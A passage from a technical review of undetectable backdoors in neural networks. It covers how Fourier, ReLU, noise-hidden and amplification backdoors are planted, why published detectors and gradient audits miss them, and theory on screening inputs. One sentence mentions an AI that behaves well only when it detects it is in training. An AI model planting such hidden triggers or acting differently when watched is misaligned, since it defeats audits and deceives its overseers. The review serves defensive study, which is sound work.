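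The Fourier backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have such structure. Its assumption fails only if an efficient quantum algorithm works on every lattice, so an algorithm for one special family does not refute it. Anthropic told the cryptographers that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this and other findings in the papers "meaningful evidence" for the security of mainstream systems built on such lattices. Anthropic takes a similar view of its three other papers, according to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, but that statement concerns systems that use module lattices.

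The new attack is more relevant to the signature backdoor that Ngo and colleagues built with Dilithium2, a scheme that became part of NIST's ML-DSA standard. An efficient attack on Dilithium2 would let outsiders forge the signatures that trigger the backdoor. But CIRG expects the current attack to require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations at Dilithium2's size. It also expects the attack to improve soon.

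A separate line of attack may extend to unstructured lattices. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem requires exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that the cryptographer Nigel Smart had ChatGPT write, extends one such attack to general lattice reduction. For the basic structured case, the running time has the form 2^(O(N/√log N)), where N measures the size of the problem. With base-2 logarithms, the divisor √log N is only about 3 when N is a thousand and 4.5 when N is a million, so the running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of N. The backdoor's assumption rules out only algorithms whose running time stays within such a power. Smart's document says that it does not describe a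 practical attack.

### An implementation in ordinary Python

Collins and colleagues built the Fourier backdoor in September 2026 to test whether the attack requires specialised cryptographic software. They found that it does not, and used only numpy and scipy, two standard libraries for scientific computing. The finished network computes cosines and a weighted sum, as a network without a backdoor would, and contains no code that checks for a trigger.

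They wrote two programs for drawing the weights. The first generates ordinary Gaussian vectors and keeps those whose inner product with the key falls close enough to a half-integer. The second draws from the pancakes directly, by choosing a layer at random and placing the vector on it with a tiny deviation. At the first setting they tried, the first program kept only about one vector in five. At stricter settings with larger keys, it would have needed between 10 million and 100 million attempts to produce 1,200 weight vectors, while the second discards none.

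The main test used 6,000 training examples, 64 input coordinates, 1,200 neurons and a key covering 10 coordinates. The backdoored network was 68.8% accurate on ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for one without a backdoor. The table shows the share of predictions changed by adding the real key or a random fake one.

| Largest allowed distance from a half-integer | Program | Changed by real key | Changed by fake key |
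|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | First | 82.8% | 49.0% |
| 1/1,000 | First | 99.8% | 48.8% |
| 1/1,000 | Second | 99.9% | 50.0% |

The weaker result in the first row follows from the margin assumption. The combined error in the features can be around √1,200/10, or about 3.5, which is large enough to outweigh many scores. Tightening the tolerance to 1/1,000 reduces this error to about 0.035. In the last column, a random key changes about half of all predictions, so the network was far from robust even against someone with no secret.

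Collins and colleagues then used six statistical tests to try to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. Three tested whether the weights followed a normal distribution and whether they were more correlated than random noise would be. The other three compared the networks' scores, their share of positive predictions and the spread of their confidence. None found a significant difference, including at the stricter tolerance. In ten further configurations, with up to 128 input coordinates and keys covering up to 40 of them, the stricter version changed at least 99.9% of predictions, and tests of the weights again found no significant difference.

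These tests are weak evidence that the backdoor is hidden at this scale. None of them checks for layers along an unknown direction, and Collins and colleagues did not try any lattice attack. They also found no difference when they ran the tests on pairs of honest networks, which suggests that the tests do not raise false alarms, but not that they could catch a backdoor. They acknowledge that they chose their sizes for convenience and that the hardness proofs do not establish whether a network this small is secure.

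### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These neurons are much more common than cosine ones, but the honest algorithm here is very simple. It draws Gaussian first-layer weights, averages the neurons' outputs and returns "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold fitted to the data. All inputs have Euclidean length 1.

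The malicious trainer picks a secret direction s, also of length 1, that has only a few nonzero coordinates, and draws weights whose variance along s is 1 + θ instead of 1. Adding λs to an input then spreads out the values entering the neurons, which raises the average output because ReLU discards negative values and keeps positive ones.

For example, suppose θ = 1, λ = 2 and the original input is at right angles to s. The standard deviation of the neurons' inputs rises from 1 to √(1 + 4 × 2) = 3, and the average output rises from about 0.40 to 1.20. The increase can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse. Much of it comes from making the input longer, since the same addition would raise the average to about 0.89 in a network without the backdoor.

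Detecting the altered weights is an instance of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction of extra variance that involves few coordinates. The presumed difficulty of sparse PCA rests on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a random network of n people where any two are friends with probability ½. Someone may also have picked k people and made them all friends with one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened if k grows more slowly than √n.

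The 2022 paper states the result for a key with fewer than about √d coordinates and any θ below a constant, in a network with roughly as many neurons as input coordinates. But θ has to be smaller than that, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the network has 10,000 neurons and 10,000 input coordinates, the key covers 10 coordinates, and θ = 1. An inspector can measure the variance of the 10,000 weights attached to each input coordinate. For a coordinate outside the key, the variance is 1, give or take about 0.014. For the 10 coordinates in the key it is about 1.1, so they stand out clearly.

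Reducing θ to 0.05 hides them from this test, but the inspector still has a slight advantage. In an honest network, the squares of all 100 million first-layer weights add up to about 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. In a backdoored one, the total is 500 higher on average. An inspector who guesses from this total is right about 50.7% of the time. As the network grows and θ shrinks accordingly, the advantage tends to zero, but only as fast as one divided by a fixed power of the network's size. This is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so the ReLU backdoor, unlike the Fourier one, does not meet the strict definition. A smaller θ also needs a larger trigger. The 2022 proof requires λ to exceed 1/θ, which here is 20 times the length of the input.

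The planted clique conjecture is also a weaker foundation than the lattice assumption. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues described the problem as widely considered infeasible, but no proof links it to the hardest cases of another problem, whereas the 2021 result provides such a link for Continuous Learning With Errors. An exhaustive search over small groups of people finds a planted clique in time n^(O(log n)), so the inspector needs far less than exponential time even if the conjecture is true. The lattice results of November 2026 do not affect the planted clique conjecture.

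## Backdoors in deep trained networks

The proofs for the Fourier and ReLU backdoors rely on an honest network's first-layer weights being drawn from a normal distribution. In most networks, training adjusts every weight, and there is no known formula for the resulting distribution. A proof of undetectability for these networks therefore needs a different description of honest networks.

Three papers from 2026 deal with this problem differently. One adds random noise to a trained network and uses the noisy version as the baseline. Another amplifies patterns that training has already produced, and offers a conjecture instead of a proof. The third keeps a random first layer but allows many trained layers after it.

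### Hiding a signal under added noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) considers a trainer who uploads an image classifier to a public repository such as Hugging Face. A user who downloads it can read every weight but did not see the training. Such a classifier usually has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. One or more fully connected layers follow, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of all its inputs. The attack changes some neurons in these layers and leaves the encoder as it was.

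If w is the list of weights of one of these neurons, the attack replaces it with

w + η + ξs.

Here η is independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate, s is a secret direction shared by the altered neurons in that layer, and ξ is a random number that differs from neuron to neuron. The trainer also finds a faint pattern that, when added to a picture, shifts its features along s. The altered neurons carry this shift forward until it raises the score of a class the trainer has chosen. The same pattern works on most pictures, so a customer who has one triggered picture and its original can recover the pattern by subtracting the original, as with the Fourier backdoor.

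The noise does not help the attack, but the proof needs it. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored network with a reference network whose altered neurons have weights w + η. Even an inspector who knew w and subtracted it would have to decide whether the remainder was pure noise or noise with extra variance along a hidden direction. This is the sparse PCA problem, which also underlies the ReLU backdoor. If it is as hard as researchers believe, every efficient inspector's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers get wider, though, as with the ReLU backdoor, it need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

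The proof is most convincing for a single layer. When the attack alters several layers, the secret direction in each depends on the random numbers used in the previous layer. The paper argues that an inspector could exploit this link only by first recovering the earlier direction, but this argument is not a full reduction to sparse PCA. The gap does not affect two of the three architectures tested, because they have only one fully connected layer.

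### Whether a noisy network is a fair comparison

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the reference is a copy of the original network with noise added, and that ordinary training would not produce such weights.

Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy copy behaves like the original. Their argument uses the margin, the gap between a network's highest score and its second highest. If a picture scores 6 for "ship" and 2 for "truck", the margin is 4, and noise that moves every score by less than 2 cannot change the answer. They assume that the original has at least a fixed margin on nearly all ordinary inputs, and that the noise moves scores by less than half that margin. The noisy copy then gives the same answers, so it has no backdoor if the original has none. A detector that never flags a clean model must pass the noisy copy,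 and if it can't distinguish the noisy copy from the backdoored network, it must pass the backdoored network too.

In the experiments, the original and the noisy copy gave the same answer on 97.17% to 99.97% of test pictures, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.24 percentage points.

This is a good answer for a buyer who cares only about behaviour. It is less persuasive for a buyer who has specified the training algorithm, because neither network in the comparison is the unmodified output of that algorithm. Such a buyer could refuse any network with added noise, just as they could refuse an obfuscated one. The theorem does not show whether they could recognise the noise. Someone who had the original weights would see at once that the weights had changed, though not necessarily how.

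The margin condition also covers only ordinary inputs, but a backdoor acts on altered inputs, where the margin may be small. The theory therefore doesn't fully rule out that noise alone makes a trigger work. The experiments suggest that it doesn't, since the triggers succeeded about as often on the noisy copies as on the originals, with average differences below one percentage point.

### The tested networks fall outside the theorem

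Choudhary and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They used photographs from CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). The table gives averages over ten runs. Attack success is the share of triggered pictures that the network assigns to the trainer's chosen class.

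| Pictures | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers | Convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
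| Traffic signs | Convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Traffic signs | Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

They then ran three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model. They scored each detector by the gap between the shares of backdoored networks and noisy copies it flagged. The average was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect detection. With ten networks of each kind per set-up, random guessing would average about 0.18, so the detectors did no better than chance overall. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two of the nine set-ups.

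Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test and works better. The noisy copies of ResNet-18 are 94.3% accurate on house numbers, while the backdoored versions average 85.2%. With a thousand labelled pictures, an inspector could measure accuracy to within about two percentage points, and would usually notice the difference if they knew what accuracy to expect. A gap this large suggests that the theorem's guarantee does not hold at these settings.

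The strength of the planted signal explains why. Let θ be the variance of the signal along s divided by the variance of the noise. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with k√((log d)/t), where d is the number of inputs to each neuron, k is the number of nonzero coordinates in s, and t is the number of altered neurons. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, so this limit is about 17. The smallest θ reported for ResNet-18 is 419k, or about 9,200.

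At that strength, the signal added to a typical neuron has a length of about 96 noise units, while the noise in all 512 of its weights has a combined length of about 23. An inspector with the original weights could find the backdoor just by measuring how far the weights had moved, even though the theorem is meant to rule out detection by such an inspector. The other two architectures also far exceed the limit. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ/k does not rise with the width of the layer, and they consider this compatible with a condition about ever wider layers. But the success rates in the table come from a much stronger signal than the theorem shows to be undetectable at these widths.

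They also tried fine-tuning the fully connected layers on a few hundred clean pictures. After 20 passes through the data, attack success on CIFAR-10 was still above 99% for the convolutional network and the transformer. It fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, and from 75.0% to 4.9% for the convolutional network on traffic signs. Fine-tuning therefore works well in some cases but is an unreliable defence.

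### Amplifying what a network has already learned

A network that can tell deer from horses must represent them differently somewhere inside. Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor from this existing difference instead of planting a foreign pattern. They find a direction in the network's internal representation that separates two classes and amplify the weights along it. They then search for an input change that moves pictures of one class along this direction, and the amplification moves them further towards the other class.

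Eggen and colleagues do not prove that amplification is undetectable. An inspector has to decide whether a single set of weights came from ordinary training or from training followed by amplification, and nobody can write down the distribution of weights that either process produces. They conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test can answer this usefully, because trained weights already contain many strong directions. The conjecture covers only inspectors who cannot train clean networks of their own for comparison. They also say they have no well-defined range of safe amplification strengths.

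One reason for caution is that the secret direction is not random. The paper acknowledges that anyone with pictures of the two classes can estimate it. CIFAR-10 has only 90 ordered pairs of classes, so an inspector could examine the direction for every pair. The conjecture holds only if natural variation among these directions hides the amplified one.

The experiments covered ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with 16 combinations of network, source class and target class. The backdoored networks assigned between 85% and 100% of triggered pictures to the target class. Clean networks misclassified the same pictures at rates from almost zero to 96%, depending on the combination. With automobiles as the source class and trucks as the target, the transformer's rate was 91% without the backdoor and 95% with it. With one type of white blood cell as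 the source and another as the target, it rose from 0% to 89%.

Even these differences may overstate what the backdoor adds, because the comparison tests the clean network with a trigger designed using the backdoored one. An attacker without a backdoor would design a trigger for the clean network directly, and that trigger might work better.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most one point in nine of the 16 combinations, but by nine points on one set of tissue images. Eggen and colleagues then tried several defences, limiting the further loss of accuracy to about 5%.

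- After pruning, which removes weights that ordinary inputs hardly use, attack success was between 44% and 100%.
- After clipping, which caps the size of the weights, it was between 35% and 100%.
- After adding random noise to the weights, it was between 55% and 100%.
- Neural Cleanse did not identify the target class reliably in any of the 16 combinations.

They also tried fine-tuning for five passes through the data and acknowledge that enough fine-tuning would remove the backdoor because it amounts to retraining. They conclude that none of the defences neutralised the backdoor while leaving the model usable.

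Their own figures for clipping suggest two exceptions, both with ResNet-18. In one set of tissue images, the trigger worked on 27% of pictures in the clean network and 88% in the backdoored one. Clipping reduced this to 35% and lowered accuracy by three points. For one pair of blood cell types, the trigger worked on 49% of pictures in the clean network, 90% in the backdoored one and 54% after clipping, which lowered accuracy by one point. In both cases clipping removed most of the backdoor's extra effect, but the network was still as easy to fool as an ordinary one.

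### Large changes that the network ignores

Bogdanov and colleagues study invariance-based adversarial examples, which reverse the usual kind because the input changes a great deal while the output barely changes. Such examples matter for embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. If a security system accepts two photographs as the same when their lists are close, someone who can alter a photograph substantially while barely changing its list can pass the altered version off as the original.

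Their backdoor works for networks that meet three conditions.

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix of random bell-curve weights to produce m numbers, with m much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that the distance between two outputs always lies between fixed multiples of the distance between the corresponding inputs. Training can otherwise adjust these layers freely.
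- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as brightness values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor key z is a random list of n entries, each 1 or −1. The trainer draws the first-layer weights so that every neuron's weighted sum of z is almost zero. Adding z to an input then hardly changes the first layer's output, and the bi-Lipschitz condition limits how much later layers can magnify the difference.

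For example, suppose a neuron has weights (0.7, −1.2, 0.5) and the key is (1, 1, 1). The weights add up to zero, so adding the key to an input doesn't change the neuron's output, which is −2 for both (10, 20, 30) and (11, 21, 31). A real key has to work for every neuron in the layer at once.

The backdoor is hard to detect because honest matrices have the same weakness. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of signs, and when m is much smaller than n, a random matrix almost certainly sends many of them close to zero. The trainer's method favours matrices with more such lists, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little from one matrix to another. The honest and backdoored distributions are therefore statistically close. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find such lists in both kinds of network, but could not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

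An outsider with realistic computing power cannot find them if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can find a nonzero list of suitably bounded whole numbers that the matrix maps even moderately close to zero. The bi-Lipschitz condition extends this to the whole network, because two outputs can be very close only if the first layer's outputs were also close.

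### Measuring the power of the key

Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as the smallest distance between outputs that any efficient outsider can achieve with two different inputs, divided by the largest distance the key holder ever gets by adding z. A strength above 1 means that the key lets its holder bring two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can. By the corresponding measure for ordinary adversarial examples, the Fourier backdoor has a strength below 1.

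Their Theorem 7 makes two guarantees for networks that meet the three conditions. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, they are:

- an inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n);
- the backdoor's strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

Here β is the distortion of the later layers, the most they can stretch a distance divided by the least. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the second formula gives a guaranteed strength of about 10²⁷/β. The theorem uses leaky ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small number, commonly 0.01. At that value, each layer can multiply β by 100, so ten layers could reduce the guaranteed strength from about 10²⁷ to about 10⁷.

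An inspector can still gain some advantage by summing the squares of all the weights, as with the ReLU backdoor. Here planting the key lowers the expected total from mn to about mn − m, because it removes almost all the variation along one direction from each of the m rows. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total falls from 1,000,000 to 999,900, while its standard deviation is about 1,414. An inspector who guesses from this total is right about 51.4% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test improves on this advantage by more than a logarithmic factor. Their guarantee therefore holds against inspectors with any amount of computing power, but the advantage it allows is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

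### The clothing demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small grayscale images of clothing. They trained an embedding model whose first layer reduces each image's 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate. In their example, they used the key to alter an image of an ankle boot. The altered image's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot image was.

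The paper uses embeddings because its theorem does not cover a typical classifier. A network with ten classes must output ten numbers, so some later layer must compress its input. Such a layer sends some different inputs to the same output, which violates the theorem's bi-Lipschitz condition.

The demonstration also had to scale up the key, z. Adding 1 or −1 to every brightness value changes each value by at most 1/255 of the range, which should not change a robust network's output. To keep the altered values within range, all the pictures were moved closer to mid-grey, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

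Substituting the demonstration's sizes, n = 784 and m = 256, into the theorem's formulas gives:

- n/m ≈ 3.06, so 2^(n/m) ≈ 8.4;
- √(nm) ≈ 448, so the guaranteed strength is about 8.4/448 ≈ 0.02, divided by β;
- √(m/n) ≈ 0.57.

The guaranteed strength of 0.02 is far below 1, and β can only reduce it, so the theorem does not show that the key holder has any advantage here. The limit on detection is also loose. The sum-of-squares test alone would be right about 58% of the time if the key's effect on the first layer were very small. Even with no distortion in the later layers, the first layer would need fewer than about 100 neurons for the strength formula to exceed 1. Bogdanov and colleagues call the demonstration a proof of concept and leave a precise estimate of detectability at particular sizes to future work.

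They tested the key's strength separately on single-layer networks with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs. The planted key produced outputs of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other search methods got no lower than 0.03, which suggests a strength of around a billion. But a matrix of this size without a planted key would almost never have a list of signs that works so well, so the statistical guarantee no longer applies. They consider it plausible that efficient inspectors would still fail to detect the planted key, but have not proved it.

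### None of the targets was a robust model

None of the three papers attacked a model trained or certified to withstand small changes to its input. Choudhary and colleagues and Eggen and colleagues used ordinary training. Bogdanov and colleagues added a penalty to keep the later layers close to bi-Lipschitz, but did not measure robustness.

Choudhary and colleagues used a trigger that can change each pixel value by up to 24/255, three times the common limit of 8/255. A guarantee up to that limit would not cover a larger trigger, so the reported success rates are weak evidence about certification.

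The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study come closest to certified ones, because they have Lipschitz limits, which designers also use to certify robustness. If the maximum factors by which the first layer and the later layers can stretch distances are both known, their product limits how far a small input change can move the output. That limit remains correct when the first layer contains a planted key, provided the buyer computes the limit from the delivered weights. The limit only rules out the output moving too much, and the key makes it move too little, so a network of this kind could contain the backdoor and still have a valid certificate against small changes.

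## What testing a delivered model can establish

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. Taken strictly, this would mean that nobody can audit such a model's robustness by testing it. How far that is true depends on the auditor's access and methods. One auditor may only be able to query the model, another may use the weights to search for adversarial examples, and a third may inspect the weights for suspicious structure.

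### How attack-based evaluation works

Most robustness tests of image classifiers use some form of projected gradient descent (PGD), commonly with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

1. Start from the picture, usually with a little random noise added.
2. Use the weights to calculate how the model's loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
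4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model gives a wrong answer or the attempts run out.

The share of test pictures that the model still gets right is its robust accuracy.

A model can score well on this test just because the attack has no useful gradient to follow. If the model first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, for example, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so step 3 has no direction to move in. Small changes that cross a rounding boundary may still fool the model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this problem, called gradient masking, as a source of deceptive robustness claims.

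AutoAttack combines four attacks partly to avoid such mistakes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a search for the smallest input change that alters the model's prediction, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

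The result of an attack also depends on the software library used to run it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same computing budget. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result that any of the 102 achieved at each size of change to the input. On CIFAR-10, one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A buyer who used the second library could easily mistake a fragile model for a robust one.

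Better attacks and better software would fix these problems, but they would not help against a backdoor. The benchmark compares each attack with the best of 102 attacks, none of which had a backdoor key, so an attack could score 100% and still miss every triggered input.

In the earlier example with small pictures, the triggered version of every picture is well inside the limit that PGD searches. But PGD searches by making small improvements, and an almost correct signature produces none. If the original model has a robust accuracy of 75% under AutoAttack, the backdoored copy can also score 75%, even though its true robust accuracy is zero.

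If an attack succeeds, it proves that the model is vulnerable, whoever trained it, but failure is evidence only about attackers who know no more than the tester.

### What each auditor can find

The table compares the three auditors on the main constructions. "Fails" means that, under the assumptions of the relevant proof, no efficient auditor of that kind can tell backdoored models from honest ones noticeably better than by guessing.

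| Backdoor | Auditor who only queries | Auditor who runs gradient attacks | Auditor who inspects the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Fails | Finds no triggered input | May notice the signature checker |
| Signature in an obfuscated network | Fails | Fails | Fails if honest trainers also obfuscate |
| Fourier | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ReLU | At most a slight advantage | At most a slight advantage | At most a slight advantage |
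| Signal hidden under noise in a deep network, as tested | Can often notice lower accuracy | Trigger searches did no better than chance | Can see the change by comparing with the original weights |

The first column covers auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers. Collins and colleagues did not try such adaptive queries on their Fourier network, but they suggest doing so as a next step. The theorem implies that adaptive queries cannot help against a large enough network, but it does not show whether they can help against one as small as theirs.

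The definition of white-box undetectability implies that gradient attacks fail against the Fourier backdoor. Robust accuracy measured this way is computed from the weights by an efficient algorithm. If backdoored networks scored noticeably differently from honest ones, the test would be a detector, which would yield an algorithm for hard lattice problems.

The score may still be useful. Collins and colleagues' network was easy to fool even with a random fake key, so a test that allowed changes of that size would rightly have failed it with or without the backdoor. An auditor who tests only much smaller changes may correctly find that a Fourier network withstands them, because the trigger requires a larger change than the test allows.

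Auditors who inspect weights often try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse, as Choudhary and colleagues describe it, searches for a small pattern for each class that makes the model assign other pictures to that class, and it raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small pattern. This works well against a patch in the corner of a picture, but it can miss a trigger spread over the whole picture. The signature backdoor has no common pattern to find, because each picture needs its own signature. The Fourier backdoor has a single pattern that works on every input, but finding it would again solve the lattice problem.

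Given standard beliefs in complexity theory, no efficient test for even simple patch triggers can work on every network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has a patch that forces a chosen class whatever the rest of the picture contains. It proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class that researchers believe contains harder problems than NP does. The problem is harder because an auditor must search through the possible patches and also check each one against every possible picture. This is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some networks are hard to audit, whereas the cryptographic proofs show how a trainer can produce such networks on demand.

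### Robustness against strangers

A buyer might not mind adversarial examples that nobody can find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) formalize this idea in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* with a game in which a challenger trains a classifier and gives the attacker a fresh example with its correct label. The attacker can query the classifier and draw more examples, and wins by changing at most b bits of the example so that the classifier mislabels it. In one version, the classifier may also answer "tampered", and the attacker then loses. The classifier is computationally robust with risk α if no efficient attacker wins with probability more than negligibly above α.

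Garg and colleagues show that this can be much easier to achieve than true robustness. They start with any vulnerable classifier and attach to every example a digital signature on its content and the key for verifying that signature. The new classifier checks the signature, outputs "tampered" if it is invalid, and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. Because each example has a fresh pair of keys, an attacker might try to substitute their own key. To prevent this, the construction stores the verification key in an error-correcting code, so the original key can be recovered even after many bits have changed.

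For example, suppose the old classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs and changing three bits can fool it on 90%. Suppose signatures have 512 bits and the code can correct 1,000 errors. An attacker with unlimited time can change three bits of content, then try every possible signature until one matches. This fools the new classifier on 90% of inputs with at most 515 changed bits. An efficient attacker who may change 1,000 bits still succeeds on only about 5%, because doing better would require forging a signature.

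A second construction always outputs a label, never "tampered". Efficient attackers almost never make it mislabel an input, but attackers with unlimited computation succeed half the time, so its labels under their attacks are no more accurate than coin tosses.

Both constructions depend on examples that arrive already signed, which ordinary photographs do not, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of robustness. They also prove a converse, that under mild conditions any noticeable gap between what efficient and unlimited attackers can do implies that some problems in NP are hard on average. Proving that such a gap exists would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

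Limits on computing power can also work against the buyer. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) traces this line of research to Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who proved in 2019, under cryptographic assumptions, that some tasks have robust classifiers but no efficient algorithm can learn them.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that their signature backdoor is close to the first construction. Garg and colleagues use signatures to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, while the backdoor uses them to create adversarial examples that only the key holder can find. If the original model has no adversarial examples, the backdoored model is computationally robust even though every input to it has an adversarial example.

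Whether computational robustness is enough depends on which attackers the buyer is worried about. It is enough for a company that filters spam if the company trusts its supplier and worries only about spammers, who don't know the supplier's secrets. It doesn't protect the bank from a trainer who sells approvals, because the attacker in the game that defines it gets the classifier and fresh examples but not the trainer's key. Nor does it protect the bank if someone steals the key from an honest trainer.

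Customers who buy triggered inputs without the key are no more dangerous than strangers if the backdoor is non-replicable, like the signature backdoor. If the backdoor is easy to copy, like the Fourier one, a customer can become as dangerous as the trainer and can pass the key on to strangers.

### Screening inputs instead of models

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider a different task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The defender checks each input as it arrives, as the bank might screen loan applications, and does not have to judge the model as a whole. Their definition uses a game with four steps.

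1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x\*, but may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, including a full description of the function, and must decide which it is.

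A class is defendable if some defender wins with high probability against every attacker. This is possible because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that disagree on a single input and use either one as the original, so the defender could not tell whether it had received the original or the backdoored function.

With unlimited computing power, how well the defender can do depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with 20 input coordinates, for example, have a VC dimension of 21. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 − Θ(VC × ε), or 1/2 if that is larger, where ε is the share of inputs that the backdoor affects. The Θ means that VC × ε is exact up to a constant factor. Defence therefore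 works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defender relearns the function from the delivered model's outputs. Suppose the VC dimension is 21 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the delivered model, and uses these labeled inputs to predict the output on the suspicious input. The chance that the sample includes any input on which f and f\* differ is at most 20%. If it includes none, the prediction follows the original function and is very likely to be right. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the model's output. With enough repetitions, the defender provably succeeds at least 99.9% of the time.

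The general prediction method takes exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable.

Some classes have a much faster defence. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If the inputs are random bits, only one in 2³⁰, or about a billion, follows a given path of 30 questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million therefore follows a path that long. A backdoor that affects a tiny share of inputs needs a long path to single them out, so the defender only has to count the questions on an input's path and raise an alarm if there are too many.

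Neither method extends to all programs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the original function gives answers that look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored function uses a modified key that gives the same answers on every input except the trigger, for which the function stores the opposite answer. After obfuscation, the defender can't tell the two functions apart. A defender with the original key could check the answer immediately, and Christiano and colleagues suggest studying defenders who know more about how the model was made.

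The positive results don't cover the 2022 signature backdoor, because its triggers are not random. The trainer designs the backdoor so that only inputs with valid signatures activate it, and ordinary data almost never contain a valid signature. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the application that motivated them. That application is an AI system that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training, and its trigger need not be random either.

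Kaneko's later theorem on data poisoning is similarly limited, because it does not apply to classes rich enough to contain one-way functions.

### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether one detector could catch every possible backdoor with unlimited computing power. They assume the attacker poisons the training data but does not interfere with the training itself. The detector receives the trained weights and some clean examples, and must decide whether the training data was poisoned. Its error rate is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so random guessing has an error rate of 1/2.

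The detector must keep its error below a limit α for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by at most β. If β = 0.001, someone who knew both distributions could tell which one a single example came from with an error of at most 0.05%.

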